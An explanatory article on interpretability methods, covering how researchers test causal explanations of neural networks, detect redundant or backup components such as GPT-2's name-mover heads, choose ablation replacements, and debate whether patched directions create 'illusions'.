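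Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. If two algorithms predict the effects of every intervention that a researcher cares about, the researcher can use either to control the network. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes will be less satisfied with two candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and suggest also requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be more than one valid alignment between a network and an algorithm.

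### Models that agree on the data but not under interventions

Some rival explanations fit all the recorded data but predict different results for an intervention, as Woodward's two systems of equations did. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues studied how many interventions a researcher needs to perform before the remaining explanations agree about the results of all other interventions (*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026).

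In their task, an image shows three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise the third. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the recorded images, high digits are always close to red and low digits close to green, so a network could use either the shapes or the colours. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to use colour.

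More recordings of the same kind can't solve this problem. Suppose two explanations fit every recording but imply different results for 40 per cent of the possible interventions. Any conclusion a researcher draws from the recordings alone will differ from at least one of the explanations on at least 20 per cent of interventions, so it will be wrong about that many if that explanation is true.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore choose interventions to eliminate explanations:

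1. Start with all the candidate explanations that fit the recordings.
2. Find the cheapest intervention about which some of the remaining candidates disagree. In the main experiments, an intervention changes a digit's colour, which costs more for a larger change, or swaps the digit for another.
3. Carry it out on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree, within a small tolerance, about every intervention up to a chosen cost.

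If the true explanation was among the original candidates, it is also among those that remain. All the remaining candidates then correctly predict the network's response to every intervention within that limit, including those nobody carried out, so the researchers don't need to know which candidate is true.

They tested the method on 18 networks, with 10 images each. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and used about an eighth of the total resources needed when choosing interventions at random. The true explanation was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images, and the final predictions were correct in all 1,728 runs on these images.

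The method can fail without warning if no candidate is correct. The researchers built three networks in which one neuron seemed to record whether the first digit was high or low, but the output depended on a separate part of the network. All the candidates wrongly treated this neuron as a cause of the output, and because they agreed, the method did not test it. When the researchers allowed interventions on the neuron and let the method use more resources, 97 per cent of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees, so it is worth testing some predictions on which all the candidates agree.

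In these experiments, the researchers also knew where to intervene, because they had designed the networks so that a single neuron represented each digit. If a network spread the same information across many neurons, researchers would first have to learn an alignment map between the neurons and the algorithm's variables, and an overly flexible map could make a false explanation pass the test.

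## When several components can produce the same effect

A component can help produce a model's output even though removing it changes nothing, because another component takes its place or was already doing the same thing. An experiment that removes one component at a time will then miss a real cause. Philosophers know this problem well because it shows that an effect doesn't always depend on its causes.

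### Two assassins

Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, doesn't fire. If A had not taken aim, B would have killed the dictator instead. The death therefore doesn't depend on A taking aim, even though A caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to illustrate preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and stops a second potential cause from producing it.

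Suppose instead that both had fired and their bullets had struck at the same moment. This would be overdetermination, where two causes produce an effect that either would have produced alone, and neither stops the other. Here too, preventing just one of the shots would not have prevented the death.

David Lewis handled the first case with his rule that c causes e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e. A's bullet would not have been halfway to its target if A had not taken aim. By this time B has already decided not to fire, so the dictator would have lived if the bullet had not been there. This second step relies on the ban on backtracking, because we have to remove the bullet in mid-air without supposing that A never fired. No such chain leads from B to the death, so B is not a cause of it.

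Chains don't help with overdetermination, because the death doesn't depend on either bullet at any point in its flight. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory, since people have no clear judgement about them. But chains also fail in some cases where people's judgement is clear. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock is on its way the whole time and would have broken the bottle anyway, so the breaking never depends on Suzy's rock.

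In 2000 Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a range of small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens, or if a chain of such influences connects them. If Suzy's rock had been lighter, the bottle would have broken a little differently, but the weight of Billy's rock made no difference. It is hard to say how small the changes must be, but some limit is needed, because Billy's rock would have arrived first if he had thrown it early enough.

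### When dependence does not carry over

Lewis's use of chains makes causation transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The philosopher Ned Hall described a case where this seems wrong. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Lewis accepted that the boulder caused the survival, and suggested that we resist saying so because we confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this one did.

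Dependence is not transitive, whether or not causation is, and Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that it will rarely be transitive in neural networks. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to neuron B and subtracts 1 from neuron C, and the output is B + C. Changing A changes B, and changing B changes the output, but changing A does not change the output.

The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives conditions under which, if B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output also depends on A. This holds if every route from A to the output passes through B and A can set B to any value B can take. The whole residual stream after a layer could be such a bottleneck. A single head or neuron usually isn't, because information can flow around it. An arrow in a circuit is therefore evidence only about the two components it connects.

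So a search that keeps only components that affect the final output can also miss steps of the calculation. An earlier study had searched Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the circuit that continues a numbered list. The circuit contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing led into it. Mueller repeated the search using this feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers led to features for lists of numbers, which led to features for increasing sequences. The circuit also contained features for a certain citation format, though these may only reflect the prompts he used. Searching for local effects finds more of the steps, but also more incidental components.

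### Overdetermination and preemption in a network

An invented network shows which experiments reveal redundant components. It has a main component M and a reserve R, and its score is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Both components write 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt there are three possibilities:

- Addition: M and R each write 2, and the score is their sum.
- Overdetermination: M and R each write 4, but the score can't exceed 4.
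- Preemption: M writes 4. R writes 4 only if M has written nothing.

| Structure | Score after noising M | After noising R | After noising both | After denoising M | After denoising R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdetermination | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Preemption | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time finds nothing in the last two rows. Denoising finds both components under overdetermination, but only M under preemption. The reserve component, R, is inactive in the clean run, so copying its clean activation has no effect. To find R, a researcher has to remove M before testing R.

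Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would reveal the main component in a case of preemption. This is true only if the reserve makes up for less than the whole loss. Here it makes up for all of it, so ablating M has no effect on the score.

If we remove what M wrote but freeze R at its usual value of 0, the score falls from 4 to 0. Similarly, in Lewis's chain, the dictator survives if the bullet vanishes after B has stood down. The drop in the score is M's direct effect, which path patching measures. Freezing R doesn't help under overdetermination, because R's usual value is then 4 and the score doesn't change.

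Two components can be redundant on some prompts without having the same function. In an example from Mueller, one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both make a country's name more likely. If every prompt in a study contains both kinds of term, each neuron may look unimportant, but more varied prompts could separate them. When Mueller wrote in 2024, there were known cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. He thought the effects would add up in most cases, so each component would still be detectable.

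### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-known case was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, where removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which could train the network to work without any particular part.

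McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token, calculated by converting the layer's output straight into logits. The second was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts.

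If later layers don't compensate, the total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as that layer's direct effect, because ablation also removes information that later layers might use. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although the model compensated only partially.

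The second mechanism was that the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it by less after the ablation. A model can therefore compensate for the loss of a component without any other component taking over its function.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

### Measuring self-repair

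Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the training data, using a million tokens for some of the models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating the head removes this contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

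Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it was larger than the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head. So no fixed correction, such as adding back 70 per cent, would recover a head's importance from its ablation score.

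Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into logits. It divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to influence,

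change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rescaling has offset 0.19 of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

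The type of ablation affects this mechanism. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zeroing its output shortened the residual stream every time, while replacing it with the head's output from other text did so 91 per cent of the time. For another head, zeroing the output could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping.

MLP neurons that partly cancel the outputs of earlier components also contribute to self-repair. Only a few neurons do this for any given prompt, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and a later neuron cancels 0.3 of it. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.2. The measured self-repair is again 0.3, but nothing has replaced the head. High self-repair is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a backup.

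### Layers that correct each other

Cancellation of this kind seems to be common in newer models, even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

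A negative similarity doesn't show that one layer responds to the other. Both read nearly the same stream, so something earlier in it could be a common cause of both contributions. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded what the next layer wrote. The more they amplified the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer could write in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly making up for it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different mechanism from the ordinary corrections.

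The corrections are selective. The researchers estimated how the next layer responds to a small change along each of many directions. A response of −1 means the next layer cancels the change completely, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. Along the directions that mattered most in the previous layer's contribution, the responses clustered around these two values. If a layer writes 2 units along a direction with a response of −1, the next layer writes −2, and later layers receive nothing from either. The first layer seems to have a large effect there if judged by its own output, but removing those 2 units changes almost nothing after the next layer.

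This mechanism can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. The researchers suggest that dropout in these models may be the reason. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent, so the model learns it during training.

### Removing groups of heads

To find out whether two groups of components, A and B, can stand in for each other, we can remove them separately and together. Let E be the fall in the metric after noising. The cross-interaction is

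xINT(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

If either group is enough for a score of 1, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs 1, so xINT is 1. If the network needs both, each removal costs 1 and so does the joint removal, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive value means that each group matters more once the other has gone, and a negative value means that it matters less. (For the interaction between one component and the rest of the network, INT, the signs are reversed: an OR gate gives −1 and an AND gate gives 1.)

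Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the indirect object circuit and the 118 outside it, and noised them on 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less harm than removing only the circuit's 26 heads on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51, or −2.52 before rounding. Its size is the difference between the effects of removing the outside heads with and without the circuit. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone. So the outside heads help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when it isn't.

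A standard faithfulness test removes the heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is intact. It measures the loss of 1.44 but doesn't show that the same heads would do harm in other circumstances.

Group removal can also correct an account of how components fit together. In another task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier research had described the first few MLP layers mostly as a chain, with each layer relying on the ones before it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216 (the cross-interaction), so the two layers' functions partly overlap, and single-layer scores understate their combined effect.

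### Which heads are really backups

The scores of the three name movers show how redundancy can hide a component.

| Name mover | PIE | Interaction | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |

Head 9.9, the earlier example, matters far more under denoising than under noising. The noising result for head 9.6 is even more misleading, because removing that head improves the model's performance. A researcher who relied only on noising would conclude that head 9.6 makes the correct answer less likely.

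Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether these heads make up for the loss of the name movers by measuring how much each one matters before and after removing all three name movers. The last column below is the NIE plus the cross-interaction.

| Head | Similar to a name mover? | Interaction with the rest of the network | NIE with name movers intact | NIE with name movers removed |
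|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Yes | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | No | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly change, although they behave like name movers and have the negative interaction one might expect of a backup. Heads 10.2 and 11.2, which don't closely resemble name movers, change the most.

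The original selection may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their direct effects after the knockout, so a head that makes the same contribution with or without the knockout could qualify. They also used averages as replacement values, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

The effect of removing head 10.7, a negative name mover, changes more than that of any other head in the table. Removing it raises the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are intact, but lowers it by 0.27 when they aren't. Rushing and Nanda note that earlier work partly explained the backup behaviour by copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that the model is already predicting. When the name movers are gone, such a head has less to suppress. The late MLP layers of McGrath's model behaved similarly.

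### How to look for redundant components

These results suggest the following procedure for checking whether a component with a small effect is really unimportant:

1. Noise and denoise each component separately. If denoising has a much larger effect than noising, something else in the network may be doing the same job.
2. Compare each component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. If ablation costs less, later components or the rescaling step are making up the difference.
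3. Group components that seem to have the same function, and remove each group together. Compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.
4. While a group is absent, measure every other component again. Record how much each effect has changed, since a large effect alone doesn't show that a component is a backup.
5. Test each suspected backup in all four conditions: with both it and the main group intact, with either one removed, and with both removed.
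6. Repeat the main comparisons with another type of ablation, and look at single prompts as well as averages. As a control, remove random groups of the same size.

Noising head 10.2 has an effect of only 0.052, and the first two steps would give little reason to suspect it. The fourth step reveals it, because its effect rises to 0.312 once the name movers are removed.

The procedure depends on grouping components sensibly, since nobody can test every group. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing all 10,296 pairs is manageable in a model of this size, but it can miss components that produce the effect. If any one of three components can produce it alone, removing two of them changes nothing because the third still works.

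As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time and keeps whichever has the greatest effect. This works well when backups are imperfect. But when redundancy is complete, no single removal has any effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first component. He therefore also recommends injecting activations where a component is normally inactive, and testing search methods on small networks with overdetermination and preemption built in.

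### Interaction as information

Since no feasible search can separate every interaction from the effects of single components, Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions and learn from them rather than try to eliminate them. Epidemiologists already do this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infection by a stomach bacterium in younger people and less in older people, a difference that an average over all ages would have hidden.

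In the indirect object circuit, the size and sign of the interaction broadly match what the heads do. The interaction is negative for the name movers, which behave like inputs to an OR gate, and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name, which behave like inputs to an AND gate. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive interaction, because other heads partly offset their harmful effect.

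However, interactions with the same sign can arise in different ways. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the network as a whole. But removing an S-inhibition head makes the detectors less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. Only the cross-interactions show this difference, and researchers could interpret them because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the groups of heads do. Where functions are spread across many components, an interaction may mix several relationships and have no simple meaning.

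Vaidvanathan and colleagues also suggest that measuring interactions can identify cases where researchers can trust their conclusions without a combinatorial search, but an interaction near zero doesn't make it safe to skip the group knockouts. In their own results, head 11.2 has an interaction of only 0.002, the smallest in the table of backup heads, yet it switches from harming the model to helping it when the name movers are removed. The single-component interaction compares a network running entirely on the clean prompt with one running entirely on the corrupted prompt. A head can have the same effect in both but a different one when only some of the other heads are missing.

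## When an intervention disturbs more than its target

Redundant components can make an experiment miss a real cause. An experiment can also mistake an intervention's target for a cause, if the intervention changes the output by a route that doesn't involve the target.

### The intervention as a confounder

Interventions are meant to remove confounders, but an intervention can itself be a confounder. In the placebo example, handing out the pill was a common cause of the drug in patients' blood and of the recoveries that came from hope. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it affects the outcome by a route that doesn't go through the target, like a thumb too thick to press one key at a time. Such an intervention violates Woodward's condition M2, and also M4 if the other route runs through another cause of the outcome.

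In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite one activation and affect the rest of the network only through it. If the target is the activation itself, the intervention disturbs nothing else directly. But researchers usually want to know about something the activation represents, such as the position of a name, and the new values may differ from the old ones in other ways too. The risk is greatest when no input would produce the inserted activation, either at all or alongside the other activations in the run. Training fits the later layers only to activations that inputs produce, so their response to anything else may have little to do with how the network normally works.

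*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An activation is four numbers, and the output is the first minus the second, plus half the third, plus half the fourth. On every natural input the first two numbers are equal, so they cancel. The table shows what happens when we copy numbers from one input's activation, (3, 3, −1, −1), into another's.

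| What we copy | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| The first and second numbers | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |
| The third and fourth numbers | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Everything | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |

The third and fourth numbers account for the difference between the two outputs, but copying only the second number gives exactly the output of the other input, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the second number accounts for it. The second number is still a cause of the output in Woodward's sense, because setting it changes the output, but its natural changes never make a difference to the output. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

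### What to put in place of an activation

Every ablation has to replace the original activation with something, so it adds something as well as removing something.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including any constant part | A state that later layers never normally meet |
| Mean over many inputs | Whatever varies between inputs | A blend that no single input produces |
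| Value from a random input | The connection with the present input | False information about the present input |
| Best constant | Whatever varies between inputs | A correction for faults elsewhere in the network |

The invented example below shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. Three components each write one number, and the table gives the average squared change in the output after each kind of ablation. The second and third components write 1 and −1 equally often.

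| Component | Zero | Mean | Random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 10, and later layers subtract 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes 1 or −1, and later layers use only the square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes 1 or −1, and later layers use the number itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the third component affects how the output varies from input to input. Zero ablation still makes the first component look by far the most important, because later layers rely on its constant value. Mean ablation corrects this, but it makes the second component look as important as the third, because it sets the second component to its mean of 0, a value that component never outputs. Replacing each component's output with its value on a random input ranks the components correctly. But this doubles the third component's score, because the replacement has the wrong sign half the time, which is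 worse than supplying no information.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean ablation when cutting a model down to the components a task needs. With zero ablation, the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper attributes this to the residual stream, which all components share, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal range.

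*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the best constant, meaning the one that gives the lowest average loss. The paper proves that this never raises the loss more than zero, mean or resample ablation does. There is no formula for the constant, but gradient descent finds good approximations. Of the four methods, this one is the least likely to make a component look important because of damage the replacement did, but the replacement can also improve the network by itself. Suppose that a network's output is always 1 too low, and that a useless component always adds 0 to it. The best constant is then 1, and "removing" the component improves the network. The best constant may also be unnatural, as it is for the third component in the table, where it is 0.

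### How far patched activations depart from natural ones

An activation from a real input is natural by itself but may not fit the rest of the run. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing parts of natural activations often produces unnatural ones. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The only convex shape that rules this out is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because inside it each number can vary within its range regardless of the others.

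They then tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping directions found by Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to swap.

For each altered activation, they identified the natural activation it was supposed to imitate. They compared the two sets using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set have to move to turn it into the other. For example, turning {0, 2} into {1, 5} takes moves of 1 and 3, so the distance is their average, 2. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural ones. All three methods produced distances above the baseline, including the autoencoder, which was only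 supposed to reproduce the activation. Some departures from natural activations do no harm, so conclusions drawn with these methods aren't necessarily wrong.

A departure is most clearly harmless when the next layer cancels it. If W is the next layer's weight matrix, h is an activation, and v is a departure with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so nothing downstream changes. A departure can also be harmless if later layers respond only to a number's sign. Suppose that natural activations include (1, 0.5) and (5, 3), and that only the sign of the second number matters. Copying the second number from the first activation into the second gives (5, 0.5), which may never occur naturally but produces the same output as (5, 3).

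Whether a departure v is harmless depends on the claim being tested. If Wv = 0, v doesn't change the layer's output, so it doesn't affect a claim about that output, but it can still undermine a claim about what a single neuron contributes to it.

To show how a departure can do harm, Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which an activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
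unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the effect of adding this vector to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
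| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, plus the vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, plus the vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector moves both class B inputs into class A, as we would expect if it represented the difference between the classes. But the first input's whole score comes from unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway.

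They also moved the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The score fell to 0, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural activations had produced the effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact average of the two class A activations, and no input produces that either. The network gives a positive score to both class A activations but not to their average, so a mean isn't necessarily a safe replacement.

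A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a number k comes from elsewhere in the input, and the answer is whichever of these is highest, with ties going to the earlier class:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
B = 0.25
C = unit 3 + k − 1

For the first class B input plus the vector, A and B are both 0.25 and C is k − 0.5. The answer is A when k is 0.5, as the researcher expects, but C when k is 1. On natural inputs unit 3 is 0, so the answer can be C only if k is above 1.25. A researcher who tested the vector only at k = 0.5 would not discover that it lowers the value of k needed for the answer to be C.

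### Training patches to look natural

Grant and colleagues propose an extra term in the training of distributed alignment search that penalises departures. Let ĥ be the patched activation, and let h* be the average of natural activations from inputs that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. The term is

½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where the first part measures the distance between the two and cos is their cosine similarity. The researcher multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds it to the method's usual loss.

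In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the new loss term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained with only a version of the new term, applied to just the directions that matter. This lowered the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent with either loss.

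Directions learned with the new term also worked better on classes that were not in their training data. Across 30 training runs, those with a greater distance in training tended to have a lower IIA on new classes, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that IIA. This association may not be causal, because the runs used different losses and the choice of loss could affect distance and IIA separately.

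The method needs natural inputs with the right combination of values, and the researchers had to generate these specially for the language model. If two variables always go together, no such input exists. Grant and colleagues also warn that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### A direction that appears to carry the behaviour

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching along a single direction can mislead. In its smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first number is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but doesn't vary between inputs. The third carries x to the output.

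The table shows the result of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Copying the value along the diagonal of the first two numbers means using the distributed alignment search formula with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

| What we copy | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
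| The value along their diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal looks as good as the third number, although copying both of the numbers that make it up does nothing. The two runs differ by 4 in the first number, which is a difference of 4/√2 along the diagonal. Adding this much along the diagonal raises the first two numbers by 2 each. The disconnected number supplies the difference between the runs, and the dormant number passes it on to the output. (The false gender direction in *Parasite Features* works in much the same way.)

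Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They looked for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, searching at the last token in two places between these groups of heads. One was the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the other was the residual stream after that layer. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in each place, and tested both directions on prompts with new names and templates.

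The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer can't affect anything downstream. This let the researchers split the MLP direction into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't. They split the residual stream direction into a part that affects the name movers' queries and a part that doesn't. A fall of more than 100 per cent in the logit difference means that the wrong name's logit was higher on average than the correct name's.

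| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

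Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

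Makelov and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route through a layer, even if the layer never stored the fact.

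### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as discoveries about how a network represents information.

They first object that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third number, with direction (0, 0, 1), carries x. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting that vector into the patching formula gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction seems to depend on a disconnected part.

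This result depends on the vector's length. The formula is meant for vectors of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. Their wider point still holds, because the diagonal's connected part points the same way and also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and looks better than the good direction. So the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

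Their deeper objection is that natural activations usually vary along disconnected directions too, so a good representation may well have a disconnected part. They also offer another description of the small network. Let p be the sum of the first two hidden numbers and q the first minus the second. The output is then p − q plus the third hidden number. On natural inputs all three terms equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. In this description, p carries a copy of x that q normally cancels. Patching along the diagonal changes p but not q.

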